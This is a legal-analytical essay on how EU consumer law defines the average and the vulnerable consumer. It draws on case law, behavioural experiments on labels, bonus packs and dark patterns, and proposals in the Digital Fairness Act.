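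A debt-relief company that buys a list of people with unpaid bills and writes to them has chosen its target group. If it advertises to the general public, a court could still reason that only people with debts have any use for the service. If the court doesn't accept that reasoning, the result depends on whether the list of causes of vulnerability is closed, because being in arrears is not a matter of infirmity or age. Hungary's competition authority took a broad view in a 2011 case about a credit institution that had left out important information. According to the European Commission, the authority considered people particularly susceptible to the offer if lenders had turned them away because of their poor ability to pay.

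The authority's conclusion is plausible if repeated refusals make people less critical of the one lender that accepts them. But poverty can also make a bad loan more damaging without making it harder to understand. Duivenvoorde argues that the benchmarks concern people's ability to deal with a practice, not how badly they would suffer from it. Article 5(3) therefore does little to help a borrower who understands a ruinous loan but takes it because nobody else will lend. Article 9(c) becomes relevant if the lender knows that this borrower is about to be evicted and uses that to hurry them.

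**A recently bereaved buyer.** Grief is not on the list either. Ondrejová classifies it as a broader form of infirmity, and cites a 2015 judgment of the Czech Supreme Administrative Court for the view that people arranging a funeral usually lack information and are much less able to make decisions. But nearly all of an undertaker's customers are bereaved, so the target-group rule leads to the same benchmark with fewer conditions, and it hardly matters whether the undertaker could foresee the effect on some part of the public.

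Article 9(c) fits better if the undertaker presses a widow to choose an expensive coffin by suggesting that a cheap one would dishonour her husband, because the undertaker knows about the death and is exploiting it. An online shop that sells her an overpriced kettle the next day doesn't know about her loss and could not reasonably have foreseen its effect. These rules protect her there only if the kettle page would mislead or pressure an ordinary buyer.

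### Why "credulity" is hard to apply

The European Commission says that credulity covers groups who more readily believe specific claims. It calls the term "neutral and circumstantial", meaning that any consumer could belong to such a group for some reason. Duivenvoorde objects that age and infirmity point to a reason why someone might be easy to mislead, whereas credulity only restates that the person is easy to mislead.

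A group defined by its credulity is hard to identify without circular reasoning. If an authority defines the group as the people who believed an advertisement, the advertisement misled the whole group, and every practice that deceived anyone would fail the test. Duivenvoorde warns that Article 5(3) could then cover practically everything, and advertisers would have to make every message foolproof. To avoid this, the authority has to define the group by a characteristic other than having believed the advertisement, such as an illness or heavy debts. But then that characteristic explains the vulnerability, and the word "credulity" adds very little. If no such characteristic exists, the group is not clearly identifiable and the rule covers almost nothing.

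A Finnish case shows another confusion, between caring about an issue and being credulous about it. A company promised to plant a tree for every bag of sweets it sold, although it had already agreed to plant a fixed number regardless of sales. In 2011 the Market Court in Helsinki upheld the consumer ombudsman's claim that this exploited the credulity of consumers who were concerned about the environment. But people who care about trees are not necessarily more gullible than others, and even a sceptical shopper could not have learned about the earlier agreement from a bag of sweets. Environmental concern made the promise more important to these buyers, and therefore more likely to change their decision, but it did not make the promise easier to believe.

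For Ondrejová, credulity depends on whom a person is dealing with. A well-educated pet owner may believe almost anything a vet recommends when the animal is seriously ill, and a student may trust a lecturer who falsely claims that nobody can pass the exam without a particular textbook. Someone who is trusting by nature, with no infirmity or special situation, does not qualify as vulnerable. Courts can therefore look for one of these as well as the mistake itself. However, Ondrejová also includes parents of sick children and people whose boiler has broken down, so most adults would qualify several times a year.

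The Commission's 2021 guidance gives an example that seems to avoid these problems. A website offers a winning lottery ticket to the general public, but its owner knows that it will attract only gullible people, such as those in debt. The owner has not addressed any group directly but can foresee who will respond. Even so, Article 5(3) may not be needed here, because entry 16 of the blacklist already prohibits claims that a product can help people win games of chance.

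### What national courts have done instead

The Court of Justice has provided little guidance on Article 5(3). Ondrejová's survey covers the case law of both the Court and the Czech courts, but none of the Court's judgments it cites applies that provision. *Buet* predates the Directive, and a 2013 judgment on stranded airline passengers concerns a different law.

The Czech courts have considered vulnerability most often in cases about health. In January 2014 the Supreme Administrative Court held that if an advertisement targets sick people, a court must allow for their weaker critical judgement and their greater readiness to believe in a cure. In July 2014 it added that the average person with a disease is "undoubtedly" more likely than a healthy one to believe a claim about curing it. These judgments describe sick people as credulous, but the advertisers were addressing sick people, so the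 target-group rule would have been enough without the vulnerability exception.

The courts apparently relied on general experience for such statements. That is consistent with a 2015 judgment of the Regional Court in Prague, also in Ondrejová, under which courts infer an effect on the average consumer from the form of the practice, any evidence that it influenced particular customers, and common knowledge about consumers. The same presumably applies to the average member of a vulnerable group. This approach makes cases easier to bring, but it allows judges to rely on stereotypes about the old or the sick.

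Another Czech case concerned a sales presentation whose organiser promised visitors three whole salamis and a large neck of pork but did not hand them over. The Municipal Court in Prague found in 2014 that the promise alone could influence a consumer's decision. It observed that people at such presentations are largely capable of believing completely unrealistic arguments. Ondrejová discusses the judgment under the heading of old age, but the reasoning she describes concerns people who attend presentations, whatever their age.

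Some national authorities have taken vulnerability into account while keeping the average consumer as the benchmark. Italy's competition authority treated false promises to cure serious illnesses as especially grave infringements because they could influence sick people. In a case about very small print, the higher regional court in Karlsruhe held that people with impaired eyesight can also be average consumers, so it could treat such print as potentially misleading without relying on the exception.

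Duivenvoorde found a similar flexibility in England, the Netherlands and Italy. Once courts and authorities feel that a trader has exploited people's weaknesses, they tend to presume an effect on the average consumer, even if most consumers would not have responded. Duivenvoorde accepts that this is not the most accurate way to apply the Directive but considers it necessary to protect vulnerable people. The English example is the case about prize promotions. Britain has replaced the rules applied in that case for practices from 6 April 2025, according to its official guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025).

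Using the average consumer test to protect vulnerable customers would work, but it would distort the court's reasoning. In the phone contract example, a court that wanted to help customers over 80 would have to find that the page misleads the average consumer, when it misleads only 5.7% of buyers. The trader would learn that the page was unlawful, but not which customers it had misled or what they had misunderstood. The trader would need to know both to write a better page.

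## How real consumers compare with the benchmark

Nobody can observe the average consumer, but researchers can use real buyers to test the assumptions behind the Court's reasoning. The Court has assumed that shoppers who care what a product contains read the label, and it has usually assumed that accurate text corrects a mistaken first impression. The Directive's benchmarks also imply that a reasonably careful person can resist most sales techniques, and that people who cannot belong to identifiable groups.

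### Do shoppers read labels?

In the late 2000s, researchers watched people choose everyday foods such as yoghurt, breakfast cereal and ready meals in supermarkets in the UK, Sweden, France, Germany, Poland and Hungary, then interviewed 11,781 shoppers who had picked something. The shoppers spent an average of 35 seconds on each product. About 63% looked at the front of the first pack they chose, but only 7.7% looked anywhere else on it. In the interviews, 16.8% said they had looked for nutrition information on that pack, and the share ranged from 8.8% in France to 27% in the UK.

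Most packs did carry the information. FLABEL, an EU-funded research project, checked five types of food and drink in all 27 member states and Turkey. It found nutrition information on the back of 85% of products and on the front of 48%, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research database. Many shoppers could also understand it. The supermarket researchers gave people a questionnaire to complete at home, and about half returned it. Those who did understood simplified front-of-pack labels well in the UK, Sweden and Germany, but less well in the other three countries.

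People report reading labels much more often when researchers ask about their general habits. *Relationships among Food Label Use, Motivation, and Dietary Quality* reports that 61.6% of Americans in a 2005–2006 national survey said they used the nutrition panel. The countries and questions differ, so exaggeration may explain only part of the gap. But a review of European research, *Nutrition Labeling to Prevent Obesity* (Storcksdieck genannt Bonsmann and Wills, 2012), found that people claim to use labels more than they do. Researchers can avoid relying on memory by tracking eye movements, as Bix, Sundar and colleagues (2015) did in *To See or Not to See* with American consumers handling real packages. Eye tracking records where people look, but not whether they understand or use what they see.

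These figures show that shoppers do not typically read the back of a pack on an ordinary shopping trip. A manufacturer that corrects a misleading picture only in the list of ingredients can therefore expect most buyers to miss the correction, which supports the result in *Teekanne*. The figures do not refute the Court's presumption in *Darbo*, the jam case, because it concerned only shoppers who care what a product contains. In the supermarket study, 52% of shoppers chose a product mainly for its taste and only 8% mainly for health or nutrition, so more people looked for nutrition information than gave health as their main reason. Some of those who did not look may have read the label on an earlier visit.

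### Does correct information cancel a misleading presentation?

In *Mars* the Court assumed that an oversized "+10%" band would not mislead careful shoppers. Purnhagen and van Herpen (2017), in *Can Bonus Packs Mislead Consumers?*, tested a similar pack on 126 students at a Dutch university. Some students saw a coffee pack on sale in the Netherlands that was correctly labelled as containing 10% extra, but the label was in a yellow area equal to 28% of the original pack. Others saw a version with a yellow area of the right size, with the percentage but no yellow area, or with the large yellow area but no percentage.

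Each student examined one pack for a few minutes. The researchers then took it away, asked some unrelated questions, and had the student draw a line on an outline of the pack to show how much of it was extra coffee. The correct line was 20 mm from the top. Students who had seen the correctly sized area drew the line at 22 mm on average, and those who had seen the oversized area drew it at 39 mm.

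Both groups gave almost the same answer, about 14%, when asked for the percentage. The oversized area had distorted how people pictured the amount without changing the number they reported. Even the 16 students who had seen the oversized area and correctly remembered "10%" drew the line at 33 mm on average. Purnhagen and van Herpen attribute this to anchoring, a bias in which an initial value pulls later estimates towards it, even when people know the value is irrelevant.

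The experiment contradicts the Court's assumption about perception, at least for this kind of pack. The students were probably better with percentages than most shoppers, and they had few distractions. But a false impression breaches the Directive only if it is likely to change a consumer's decision.

*Oversized Area Indications on Bonus Packs Fail to Affect Consumers' Transactional Decisions* (Purnhagen, van Herpen and colleagues, 2021) tested how 309 students judged packs of gingerbread that contained 20% extra. The extra part measured 5 cm. Students estimated it at 7.3 cm when the coloured area marking it was the right size and at 8.7 cm when the area was too large, although both packs stated the correct percentage. Seeing an ordinary gingerbread beside the bonus pack did not make their estimates more accurate.

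At the end, each student could take the bonus gingerbread, the ordinary one or €1.50. The size of the coloured area had no significant effect on what they took, or on how willing they said they were to buy the bonus pack. They rated the packs with an oversized area as less honest, but did not consider the company more manipulative. Perhaps they liked getting something extra and did not care exactly how much. The experiment may also have missed a real effect, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect as large as the earlier one on perception, and an effect on choice could well be smaller.

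The Court may therefore have been wrong about what buyers of the Mars bar perceived and still have reached a defensible result. A court applying the Directive today could find that the wrapper gives a false impression but does not distort behaviour. Prices are different, because the Court presumes that they matter to the average consumer's decision.

### Do most people resist manipulative design?

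Online sellers can shape a choice more thoroughly than packaging can, for example through dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards choices that suit the business. The European Commission's *Behavioral Study of Unfair Commercial Practices in the Digital Environment* (2022) found that 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers used at least one. Project DISCO, a technology industry policy site, reports a survey in which two-thirds of Europeans said they had encountered dark patterns on at most two services in a particular sector. These findings are compatible, because an inspector counts every such design, while users can report only the ones they noticed.

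It is harder to establish whether a design harms the people it influences. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz distinguish marketing that tries to change consumers' preferences from dark patterns, most of which aim to make consumers act against their preferences. A rise in sales could result from either. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove manipulation. When researchers showed people a neutral cookie banner on websites they had chosen to visit, 55% still accepted all cookies.

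In *The transaction test* (2026), Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues criticise research that treats a change in behaviour as evidence of manipulation. Luguri and Strahilevitz's American experiments, for example, measured such changes. For the Commission's 2022 study, Bogliacino and colleagues instead found out what people wanted before showing them an offer, then counted the choices that conflicted with those preferences.

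The experiment had 7,430 participants in Spain, Italy, Germany, Poland, Bulgaria and Sweden. They first stated how much it was worth to them for an entertainment service not to sell their data, on a scale from nothing to "€5 or more". They then chose between two packages that differed only in price and data protection. The discount for giving up data protection was always €2.50 less than the value the participant had stated. Someone who valued it at €4, for example, could save only €1.50 by giving it up, so choosing the cheaper package contradicted their earlier answer. Participants knew that consistency would affect their pay, and earned €5 for a consistent choice and 50 cents for an inconsistent one.

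Some people saw a plain page that described both packages. Others saw one of three dark patterns:

- The page replaced the information about data protection with three dots, which participants had to click to read it.
- A message next to the cheaper package urged them not to waste time looking for something to watch and promised suggestions they would love.
- The page showed the same message with a picture chosen to suit the participant's gender and personality, such as a group of friends for an extrovert.

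Some of those who saw a dark pattern then got a summary of their choice and had to confirm or change it. The researchers also divided participants at random into "average" consumers, whom they paid extra to write a short explanation of their choice, and "vulnerable" consumers, who lost money for every second they took. Bogliacino and colleagues report these rates of inconsistent choices:

| Page | "Average" participants | "Vulnerable" participants |
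|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark pattern | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Dark pattern, then a request to confirm | 46.6% | 48.6% |

Among the "average" participants, a small majority still chose consistently when they faced a dark pattern. The net increase in inconsistent choices was equivalent to about 15% of the people who would have chosen consistently on the plain page. Most people therefore did literally resist these designs, but many choices were already inconsistent on the plain page. Someone who picked a package at random would be inconsistent half the time, so the "average" participants did only moderately better than chance on the plain page and barely better when they faced a dark pattern.

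Hiding the information had the largest effect on "average" participants, increasing the rate of inconsistent choices by about 12 percentage points. The researchers also varied at random whether prices appeared as annual or quarterly amounts. The arrangement of the two formats, an ordinary feature of the page, changed the rate by about 12 points too. A regulator who looked only for recognised dark patterns would have missed this second effect.

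One objection is that people may not know what data protection is worth to them, so the mistake could lie in their first answer rather than in their choice. To avoid this problem, Bogliacino and colleagues ran a second experiment in 2025 with 409 Italians. They assigned each participant a value for every feature of the packages and paid them the difference between the total value and the price of the package they chose. Choosing the package with data protection always earned them more.

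On the plain page, 36 of 99 people chose the wrong package, almost the same proportion as in the first experiment. When the information was hidden behind dots, 79 of 100 did. This is far worse than chance, which suggests that most people compared the visible prices and did not click. They earned 2.9 points on average, compared with 4.1 on the plain page. Hiding the information could still be a misleading omission under Article 7, even though participants could have read it with a single click.

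The researchers also tested two pages that promoted different packages with the same techniques: a coloured button, an emotional message and one highlighted feature. When the page promoted the package without data protection, 55 of 103 people chose wrongly, compared with 22 of 107 when it promoted the better package. Both pages would have failed a test based only on whether the design changed behaviour. The Directive avoids this result in principle because material distortion requires an impaired ability to decide, but a page that steers people to the right package without informing them better is a difficult case.

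Asking people to confirm their choice did not significantly reduce inconsistency in the first experiment. In a market experiment on tactics such as drip pricing, which reveals charges one at a time, Bogliacino, Charris and colleagues (*Unfair Commercial Practices in a Pit Market*, 2022) found that a message intended to make people think about regret also did not help, whereas formal and informal sanctions did. Other researchers have found that dark patterns work less well when people must take a further step to pay. These experiments suggest that asking people to confirm a choice seconds after they make it is a weak substitute for changing the offer, but none tested a delay as long as the seven days the Italian authority wanted in *Compass Banca*.

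### Are vulnerable consumers a distinct minority?

The Directive's exception for vulnerable groups assumes that some people are much easier to mislead than others and that a court can identify them. According to Purnhagen and colleagues, the European Commission paid for a 2016 study of whether behavioural research could help determine who is vulnerable, and used the findings in its guidance on the Directive that year. Whether the vulnerable appear to be a small, separate group depends heavily on how researchers define them.

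The Commission's 2022 study defined "vulnerable" participants as those who had to choose in a hurry. It assigned time pressure at random, so they were the same kinds of people as the "average" participants. Without a dark pattern, time pressure raised the rate of inconsistent choices by about 8 points. A dark pattern raised it by about 9 points among participants who were not in a hurry. "Average" participants who faced a dark pattern therefore did slightly worse than "vulnerable" participants who did not.

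Dark patterns also narrowed the gap between the groups, from 7.7 points to 3.6. Bogliacino and colleagues suggest that hurry and manipulation affect largely the same people. A dark pattern cannot add an error if time pressure would have led the person to choose the wrong package anyway. If that is right, the extra effect of a dark pattern on vulnerable people may be small because many of them were already making mistakes, so a small effect does not show that they are well protected against it.

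A definition based on personal characteristics is closer to the wording of the Directive, which mentions age and infirmity. In the same experiment, neither age nor income was significantly related to inconsistent choices. More educated participants were about 3 points more likely to choose inconsistently. Researchers studying dark patterns similarly found strong evidence that people were susceptible whatever their income, education or age, and only weak evidence that these characteristics made much difference.

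Education seems to do little to protect people from ordinary misunderstandings. *The Average Consumer Benchmark From a Behavioural Perspective* (Duivenvoorde, 2015) quotes a review by the psychologist Jacob Jacoby, who reported that people misunderstand about 20–25% of the important content they read in magazines or see on television. Practically everyone misunderstood some of it, and people with doctorates did so nearly as often as people who had not gone beyond high school.

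This evidence counts against using broad categories such as "the elderly" or "the less educated" as a shortcut for vulnerability, but distinct vulnerable groups may still exist. The Commission's experiment recruited from an online panel, with age quotas that apparently stopped at 65, so it provides little evidence about people in their eighties or people with dementia. An average for a whole age group can also hide a small number of people who are very easy to mislead. The earlier phone contract example, with its invented error rates of 60% and 1%, could still describe such people, but the measured differences between broad groups are much smaller.

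A court cannot easily treat the participants who hurried as a clearly identifiable group, because the same person may be in a hurry one day and not the next. But a seller that adds a countdown clock to its page knows that it is hurrying people.

### What the evidence can establish about a legal standard

As Duivenvoorde reads it, the Court's case law assumes that the average consumer uses the available information to make well-considered decisions. Duivenvoorde objects that people have limited time and attention, struggle with large amounts of information, and make predictable errors even when they have the facts.

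An experiment by the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, which Duivenvoorde describes, illustrates the last point. When people could subscribe to *The Economist* online for $59 or in print and online for $125, 68% took the cheaper option. Ariely offered another group the same two subscriptions and a third, for print alone, that also cost $125. Nobody chose the third, but it made the combined subscription look like a bargain, and the share who took the cheapest option fell to 16%.

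Nothing in this offer is false or hidden, and reading it more carefully would not remove the effect. The effect therefore tests the benchmark better than studies in which people overlook something. An authority that met the standard of proof in *Compass Banca* could rely on such an effect, but it would also have to explain why adding a poor offer impairs anyone's ability to make an informed choice.

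The other assumption is that typical consumer behaviour exists, but Duivenvoorde points out that buyers differ in knowledge, interest, personality and culture. For example, people who know a lot about computers process an advertisement in more detail when it gives technical specifications, while beginners tend to ignore specifications unless the advertisement explains their benefits.

Duivenvoorde accepts that both assumptions may be norms, but considers it important to test them anyway, to find out how they affect consumer protection.

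Soon after the EU adopted the Directive, some legal scholars went further and argued that courts should interpret the average consumer standard more flexibly or abandon it, because nobody has the time to gather and weigh information as it requires. They also saw a contradiction in EU consumer law. It gives people cooling-off periods because they buy things on impulse, yet it judges sellers by their effect on a circumspect consumer. The scholars wanted courts to refer simply to "the consumer", who might be attentive in one case and vulnerable in another. On this view the separate exception for vulnerable groups is unnecessary and paternalistic.

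The contradiction is less serious than it looks, because a legislature can give every buyer a right to cancel without deciding that the seller did something wrong. Removing the adjectives would not solve the main problem, because a judge would still have to decide how much care to expect of "the consumer", with less guidance.

Purnhagen and van Herpen take a more moderate view. They regard the benchmark as normative, but think the word "reasonably" makes it less strict than critics often claim, and that the *Teekanne* judgment fits the findings of behavioural research. They think experiments should inform a court's decision without determining it, and that judges should weigh experimental evidence against other considerations such as the free movement of goods.

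The 2022 experiment provides the kind of information a judge needs to apply such a norm. Participants under time pressure took an average of 24 seconds to choose a package, and those who had to explain their choice took 144 seconds, part of which they presumably spent writing. The extra two minutes reduced inconsistent choices on the plain page only from 45.5% to 37.8%. A judge may still decide that buyers of a streaming service should spend two minutes choosing, but would be wrong to assume that buyers who do so will nearly always choose what they want.

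Sibony (2015), in *Can EU Consumer Law Benefit from Behavioural Insights?*, proposes bringing psychological findings into the law through presumptions. If research had repeatedly shown that a sales technique influences people, a court could presume that it does so in a new case unless the trader proved otherwise. An authority would then not need a new experiment for every website. Deciding what to presume is difficult, however. The coffee and gingerbread experiments support a presumption that an oversized coloured area misleads people about quantity, but not that it changes what they buy. The Directive requires both.

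## What should count as vulnerability

In the Commission's 2022 experiment, people made worse choices when they were hurried, while their age and income made no significant difference. Yet the Directive's exception for vulnerable groups lists age as a cause of vulnerability and does not mention hurry. Critics of the list want the law to cover temporary situations as well, or to take account of what sellers do with customers' data.

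### One buyer under three conceptions

Suppose a 41-year-old bookkeeper owes €9,000 on credit cards. At one in the morning she is looking at a €700 sofa, which the shop also offers for 24 monthly payments of €39, or €936 in total. She is healthy and understands instalment plans better than most people.

If vulnerability means belonging to a fixed group, such as children or people with dementia, she is not vulnerable, and a court would judge the page by its effect on the average consumer. A shop can apply this definition without knowing anything about a particular customer, because it only has to consider which groups are likely to visit. But the definition overlooks people who are usually careful but are not being careful tonight.

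Vulnerability could instead be a passing circumstance. The bookkeeper is then vulnerable if tiredness and worry about money make her worse at judging the offer, and she may not be the next afternoon. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024), a British study, describes people in vulnerable circumstances as more likely to suffer from subscription traps and pressure selling. Sellers can recognise some circumstances more easily than others. Debts last for months and leave records that a lender can check. A shop can foresee that some of its customers at one in the morning are tired, but it can't tell which ones.

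On a third conception, a seller can make anyone vulnerable by using the data it holds about them. Suppose the shop knows from its records that the bookkeeper compares prices during the day, but after midnight tends to buy whatever has the lowest monthly payment. It sends her a notification at 00:50 with "€39 a month" in large type and the total in much smaller type. The shop has used its knowledge of her habits to make her easier to influence. It could do the same to a rich, well-rested customer with a different weakness.

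| Buyer | Fixed group | Passing circumstance | Condition a seller creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper at one in the morning | Not vulnerable | Probably vulnerable | Vulnerable if the shop uses her data against her |
| The bookkeeper on a free afternoon, with her debts paid | Not vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable if the shop uses her data against her |
| A healthy, solvent 85-year-old | Probably vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable if the shop uses their data against them |

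### The argument for digital vulnerability

The third conception is "digital vulnerability", which Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022) describe in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* as "a universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility". It results from automated commerce, data about customers and the design of online marketplaces. A study published by BEUC (2021), the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, had already proposed a new legal approach to the imbalance between online sellers and buyers.

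Their argument starts from the premise that sellers can infer individual weaknesses from data. Micklitz, one of the paper's authors, adds in a set of slides, *Digital Vulnerability* (2023), that machine learning can be used to discover hidden biases, insecurities and fears even in people outside the legal categories. A shop can do this without a psychological theory, by sending two versions of a message to different customers and recording which version sells more to whom. It may learn that the bookkeeper buys after midnight without learning that she is in debt. The premise is plausible in this modest form, although such inferences will often be wrong about individuals.

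The next premise, that sellers can time and shape their offers to fit what they have inferred, is clearly true. An online shop, unlike a physical one, can change what each visitor sees and keep testing new versions. How much personalisation adds to ordinary manipulation is less clear. In the Commission's experiment, hiding information, which requires no data about anyone, influenced "average" participants more than a personalised picture did. But a single picture is a weak test of what a shop could do after tracking a customer for years.

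The argument also depends on buyers being unable to protect themselves. The seller learns more with every visit, while the buyer learns little about the seller's methods. Even a buyer careful enough to multiply €39 by 24 cannot see that the shop waited until 00:50 to contact her, or that it showed other customers the full price first.

If everyone has some weakness that a seller can find and use, a seller can make any buyer vulnerable. The term "universal state" goes further and suggests that every buyer is defenceless all the time, which does not follow, because many sellers hold little data, guess wrongly, or have no reason to exploit what they know. The argument better supports Helberger and colleagues' conclusion about sellers' conduct, that using digital technology to make consumers vulnerable is a clear example of an unfair practice, whoever the consumer is.

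*Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief (Albert, Sax and Helberger, DSA Observatory, 2026), bases a legislative proposal on this conclusion. It recommends treating the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care in the Directive's general clause. An authority could then establish the breach from what the seller did. But under the present clause it would also have to show that the practice was likely to materially distort behaviour, so it would still need to decide whose behaviour to consider.

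### What a universal conception would lose

If everyone is vulnerable, a separate benchmark for vulnerable people has no effect. The phone contract page in the earlier example was unfair only when judged by its effect on buyers over 80. If the vulnerable group included all buyers, its average member would be the average buyer, and the page would probably be lawful.

A book chapter by Crea and a co-author raises the same concern about people who already face a higher risk of discrimination. It considers whether assuming everyone is vulnerable would reduce protection for these people, make the law too dependent on individual characteristics, or impose too many duties on companies and individuals.

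The legal scholar Bianca Gardella Tedeschi argued in 2025 for treating older people as a distinct group. One reason is that some difficulties do not depend on profiling. An 85-year-old with failing eyesight may miss the total price on a page that is the same for everyone, and will have the same trouble with the next page. A shop can anticipate this without collecting any data. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority takes a similar position in its *Public consultation* response. It accepts that all consumers may be vulnerable from time to time, but says that children and the elderly may need targeted protection.

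However, older people differ greatly from one another, and many healthy 75-year-olds would resent the suggestion that they are easy to fool. The universal conception has an advantage here because nobody has to show that they are less capable than others to get protection.

Recognising passing circumstances raises a privacy problem. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports on a discussion that the technology industry association held in Brussels in September 2026. Participants warned that to find out whether someone is vulnerable at a particular moment, companies would have to collect or infer more about that person, possibly including their health or sexual orientation. This would conflict with data minimisation, the EU law principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need.

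The objection is strong against a duty to detect vulnerable customers but weak against a ban on exploiting what a seller already knows. The ban would require less processing of the bookkeeper's data, because the furniture shop could comply by not using her night-time purchases to time its messages.

Businesses also want to know in advance what the law allows. CIPL (2026), a data-policy think tank with corporate members, argues that EU law already protects vulnerable people through existing categories, such as children and sensitive kinds of data, and that new categories would fragment the rules further. A shop can't predict which visitors will be tired or recently bereaved, but it knows whether it designed its system to send offers when customers are most likely to give in. Uncertainty about individual customers is therefore a poor excuse for designing it that way.

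Paternalism is a more serious worry if sellers respond by refusing to serve people. If the shop denies the bookkeeper an instalment plan because its software has inferred that she is in debt, it prevents a bad decision by taking the decision away from her. She may need a sofa and have no other way to pay for it. Showing her the total price as clearly as the monthly payment would protect her and still let her choose the plan.

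Gellert argues on the blog Transformative Private Law that the concept of digital vulnerability does little to stop businesses from extracting value from people's minds and may even encourage them to do so. A rule against exploiting the bookkeeper's weaknesses would still let the shop record her behaviour and profit from it in other ways.

### From traits towards circumstances

EU and British lawmakers have so far moved mainly from the first conception towards the second. In its 2021 guidance on the Directive, the Commission wrote that vulnerability can depend on context. It also suggested that a court could assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person who experienced it. In one of the guidance's examples, which is close to the bookkeeper's situation, a lender knows that another institution has excluded a consumer who could not pay, and targets that person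 with offers designed to exploit their financial position.

The guidance does not bind courts, and it goes further than Article 5(3), which protects groups and does not mention debt. The bookkeeper therefore could not rely on the guidance with confidence.

Britain changed the statute itself, and section 247 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lists age, physical or mental health, credulity and "the circumstances they are in" as causes of vulnerability. The last phrase could cover both the bookkeeper's debts and the late hour. The circumstances need not be grave, but the trader must still have been able to foresee the vulnerability.

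The EU's AI Act, also adopted in 2024, deals with exploitation more directly. Article 5(1)(b), which *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* quotes in full, bans AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Because the effect alone is enough, a company can breach the ban without intending to.

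According to the same article, the provision's wording is unclear and it is probably not easy to enforce. The Commission tried to clarify it in guidelines published in February 2025. Under these guidelines, even temporary over-indebtedness can be a specific economic situation, but loneliness is excluded because anyone can experience it. By that reasoning, the bookkeeper's debts count, but her tiredness, which anyone can also experience, does not. If the shop uses an AI system to exploit her debts, an authority would still have to show significant harm. The extra €236 she would pay for the sofa might not be enough, though a series of such purchases could be.

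### The proposed wording of Article 5(3)

The Digital Fairness Act proposal would bring circumstances into the EU's general law on unfair practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the new list of causes of vulnerability, which compares with the present one as follows:

| The Directive | The proposal | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "mental or physical infirmity" | "disability" | A more modern word, but perhaps a narrower one, since a short illness can make someone infirm without being a disability |
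| "age" | "age" | None |
| "credulity" | "credulity" | None, so the difficulty of defining credulity without circular reasoning remains |
| No equivalent | "any specific misfortune or circumstance" | Adds situations such as debt or bereavement |
| No equivalent | "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" | Limits the new category to serious situations |

The added words come from Article 9(c), the Directive's rule on traders who exploit a misfortune. In Article 5(3), they would instead help determine whose reaction the court considers. They would also largely settle the dispute about whether the present list is closed, so a court would no longer have to classify grief as an infirmity to protect a widow.

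In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the change as a recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from categories like age. They see it as consolidating existing interpretations of the Directive. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, is more critical in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, and points out that financial pressure, exhaustion, distress or loneliness can each change how someone responds to a seller.

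Much depends on how courts interpret "gravity". The bookkeeper's debts are serious, but they do not necessarily impair her judgement. If she works out the total and buys the sofa anyway because she cannot afford to pay the full price upfront, debt has limited her options without making her easier to mislead. Tiredness is more likely to impair her judgement, but a court would probably not call an ordinary late night a grave circumstance. Her best argument is that debt and tiredness together impaired her judgement, since people who worry about debts may also sleep badly.

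The new list does not include the third conception. Having a seller hold data about her is not a misfortune for the bookkeeper, and calling it a "specific circumstance" would stretch those words, because nearly everyone who shops online is in the same position. If legislators keep the requirement of a clearly identifiable group, that would be another obstacle. An authority could perhaps define the group as indebted customers who received the shop's midnight messages, but it would have to show that the shop could foresee their vulnerability.

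### The average consumer in the proposal

Before the proposal, several organisations had asked for a more realistic definition of the average consumer and a broader idea of vulnerability. The Commission had sought views on whether to change the definition to reflect online behaviour, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommended updating it. The Dutch consumer authority, the ACM, suggested wording, quoted by Conventus Law, that describes consumers as having "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and often relying on heuristics, or mental shortcuts.

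The ACM's wording would go further than *Compass Banca*, which requires proof of a bias's effect in each case. If the law stated that consumers often rely on mental shortcuts, a court could start from that assumption. A trader would then find it harder to argue that a careful buyer would have worked everything out.

In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission describes a more conservative approach that keeps the substance of the general clause and of the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and maintains the level of consumer protection. The Court interpreted those same rules in *Compass Banca*, so it would probably continue to follow that judgment under the new regulation, whether or not the preamble repeated it. For most offers, the bookkeeper would still have to be as careful as the average consumer, with allowance for biases that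 an authority can prove.

### Personalised prices and "reasonable certainty"

Article 13 of the proposal covers traders who use profiles to charge different people different prices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would prohibit such pricing if it is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. The trader would not have to process any extra personal data to find out.

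Suppose the shop raises the price of the sofa by €60, to €760, for the bookkeeper. If it does so because she told its credit department that she could not pay her bills, it may well have the necessary knowledge, provided her situation is serious enough to count as vulnerability. If its software has only detected that she rarely compares prices after midnight, the shop may not know that she is vulnerable, even though the increase is the same.

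The threshold resembles one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which bars online platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The threshold suits age better than vulnerability, because a date of birth shows whether a customer is under 18. To be reasonably certain that someone is vulnerable because of a misfortune, a shop would have to know what happened to them, how serious it was and how it affected their judgement.

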